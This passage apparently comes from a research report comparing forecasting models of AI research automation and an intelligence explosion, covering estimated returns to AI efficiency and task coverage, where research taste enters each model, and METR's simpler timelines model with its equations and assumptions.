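| 1,000 times | 1.5 times the research | 4.6 times the research |

These figures use the paper's own elasticity of substitution, 0.61. They show why neither kind of progress is enough by itself. If AI becomes more efficient but some tasks always need a person, people become the bottleneck. If AI can do more tasks but no more work per chip, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread across more of them.

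Using recent trends, the paper estimates a return of 3.45 for AI's growing range of tasks and 1.07 for its efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for a software intelligence explosion, which happens in 49% of its simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them. Because 1.07 is so close to the threshold, even a modest effect from steadily improving taste could change the outcome. If it lowered β by a tenth, the efficiency return would rise to about 1.19. But the 95% interval for that return runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the uncertainty is far larger than the effect.

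### How the models compare

| Model | Where the gain enters | Value or range | Does it grow with capability? | What it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Labour, through the productivity advantage q | About 60 | No | Speed of research after full automation |
| GATE | No term; the closest is the scaling constant θ | Fitted to software growth of 70% a year | No | How soon software reaches its ceiling |
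| Davidson and Houlden | Extra parallel workers, through r | r of 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes | Years of progress that fit into one |
| Whitfill and Wu | Experiment compute, through the extrapolation factor x | No estimate | No | Number of useful experiments |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Share of tasks AI can do, and work per unit of compute | Returns of 3.45 and 1.07 | Yes | Whether an explosion happens |
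| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Number of effective AI researchers | γ of 0.15 to 0.3 | Yes | Whether progress accelerates |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Whole output | 3.25 per gap between median and best | Yes, by milestone | Time from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Model | Whole output | Top researcher 3.7 to 4.35 times the median | Yes | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |
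| METR's simpler model | Task automation; later taste left out | No separate value | Only through automation | Date of 99% automation |
| *The Industrial Explosion* | Learning from each robot built | Tenfold, as an example | Disputed | Time until robots double weekly |

Only the two models from the AI Futures Project multiply the whole output by taste and let taste grow, which helps explain why taste matters so much in their results. Counting taste as labour, while keeping all their numbers the same, would produce a far slower takeoff.

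Forecasters disagree more about where the human taste multiplier belongs in a model than about its size. Different readings of the survey of eight researchers put a top researcher's taste at 3.25 to 4.8 times the median researcher's, so the highest estimate is about 1.5 times the lowest. In the example with labour at 1,000 and ρ at −0.5, applying the same gain to the whole output instead of to labour changes its effect almost tenfold.

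The comparison also shows little agreement about the link between smarter AI and faster research. METR (2026), a research update that shares two authors with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls this the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop. It lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including a shortage of experiments, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

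A faster rise in software efficiency might not produce a matching rise in capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which better algorithms help only if the training run is large enough to use them. Capability would then stop rising on a fixed stock of chips, however well AI chose its experiments.

### METR's model without research taste

The February 2026 note from METR makes it possible to test whether taste matters for timelines as well as for takeoff, because its simpler model leaves out taste as a separate skill. Kwa wrote it in about 15 hours, starting from the AI Futures Model. Its two equations are

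dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v × ln(C×S/E_half)))

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that AI can't yet do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads after that.

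| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

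These are mostly educated guesses. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032, though the note gives late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. A high β and a low v delay the date most, but even a β of 0.9 only moves it to about 2034. Labour's share of the returns makes little difference because labour and compute both grow quickly.

Kwa treats early taste as part of coding, so the model already includes some of it in f. Modelling taste separately would need about six more parameters, and he wanted conservative assumptions and a model that was easier to understand and less sensitive to any one of them.

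Kwa concludes that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. That conclusion is too strong, because his model's inputs are guesses and he doubts anyone can test it on past data, since AI did so little research before 2025. One of the AI Futures modellers thought the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that his own views were more uncertain than the model's output.

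Adding taste to METR's equations gives a rough idea of what the model misses. With every range set to its midpoint, the original equations reach 99% automation in early 2033. The comparison below multiplies research output by a taste factor that follows the AI Futures Model's December settings. It treats 99% automation as the point where AI matches the top human researcher, and places the Automated Coder at a 200th of the effective compute reached at that point.

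| | METR's equations | With taste added |
|---|---|---|
| Date of 99% automation | Early 2033 | Mid-2032 |
| Time for the next 100-fold rise in effective compute | About 3 years | Just under 2 years |

So taste shortens the wait for 99% automation by about a tenth and the next stage by more than a third. The first effect is small because, on this schedule, AI has barely improved the project's judgement by the time it can do all the coding. It is therefore reasonable to leave taste out when forecasting the date of automation, but leaving it out is a serious omission when forecasting takeoff.

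Timelines would depend more on taste if it improved earlier, as P-Zero's preliminary result suggests it might. In the most extreme case, a tenfold gain from January 2026 would bring 99% automation forward by about two and a half years if it multiplied the whole output, a year and eight months if it multiplied experiment compute, and six months if it multiplied labour.
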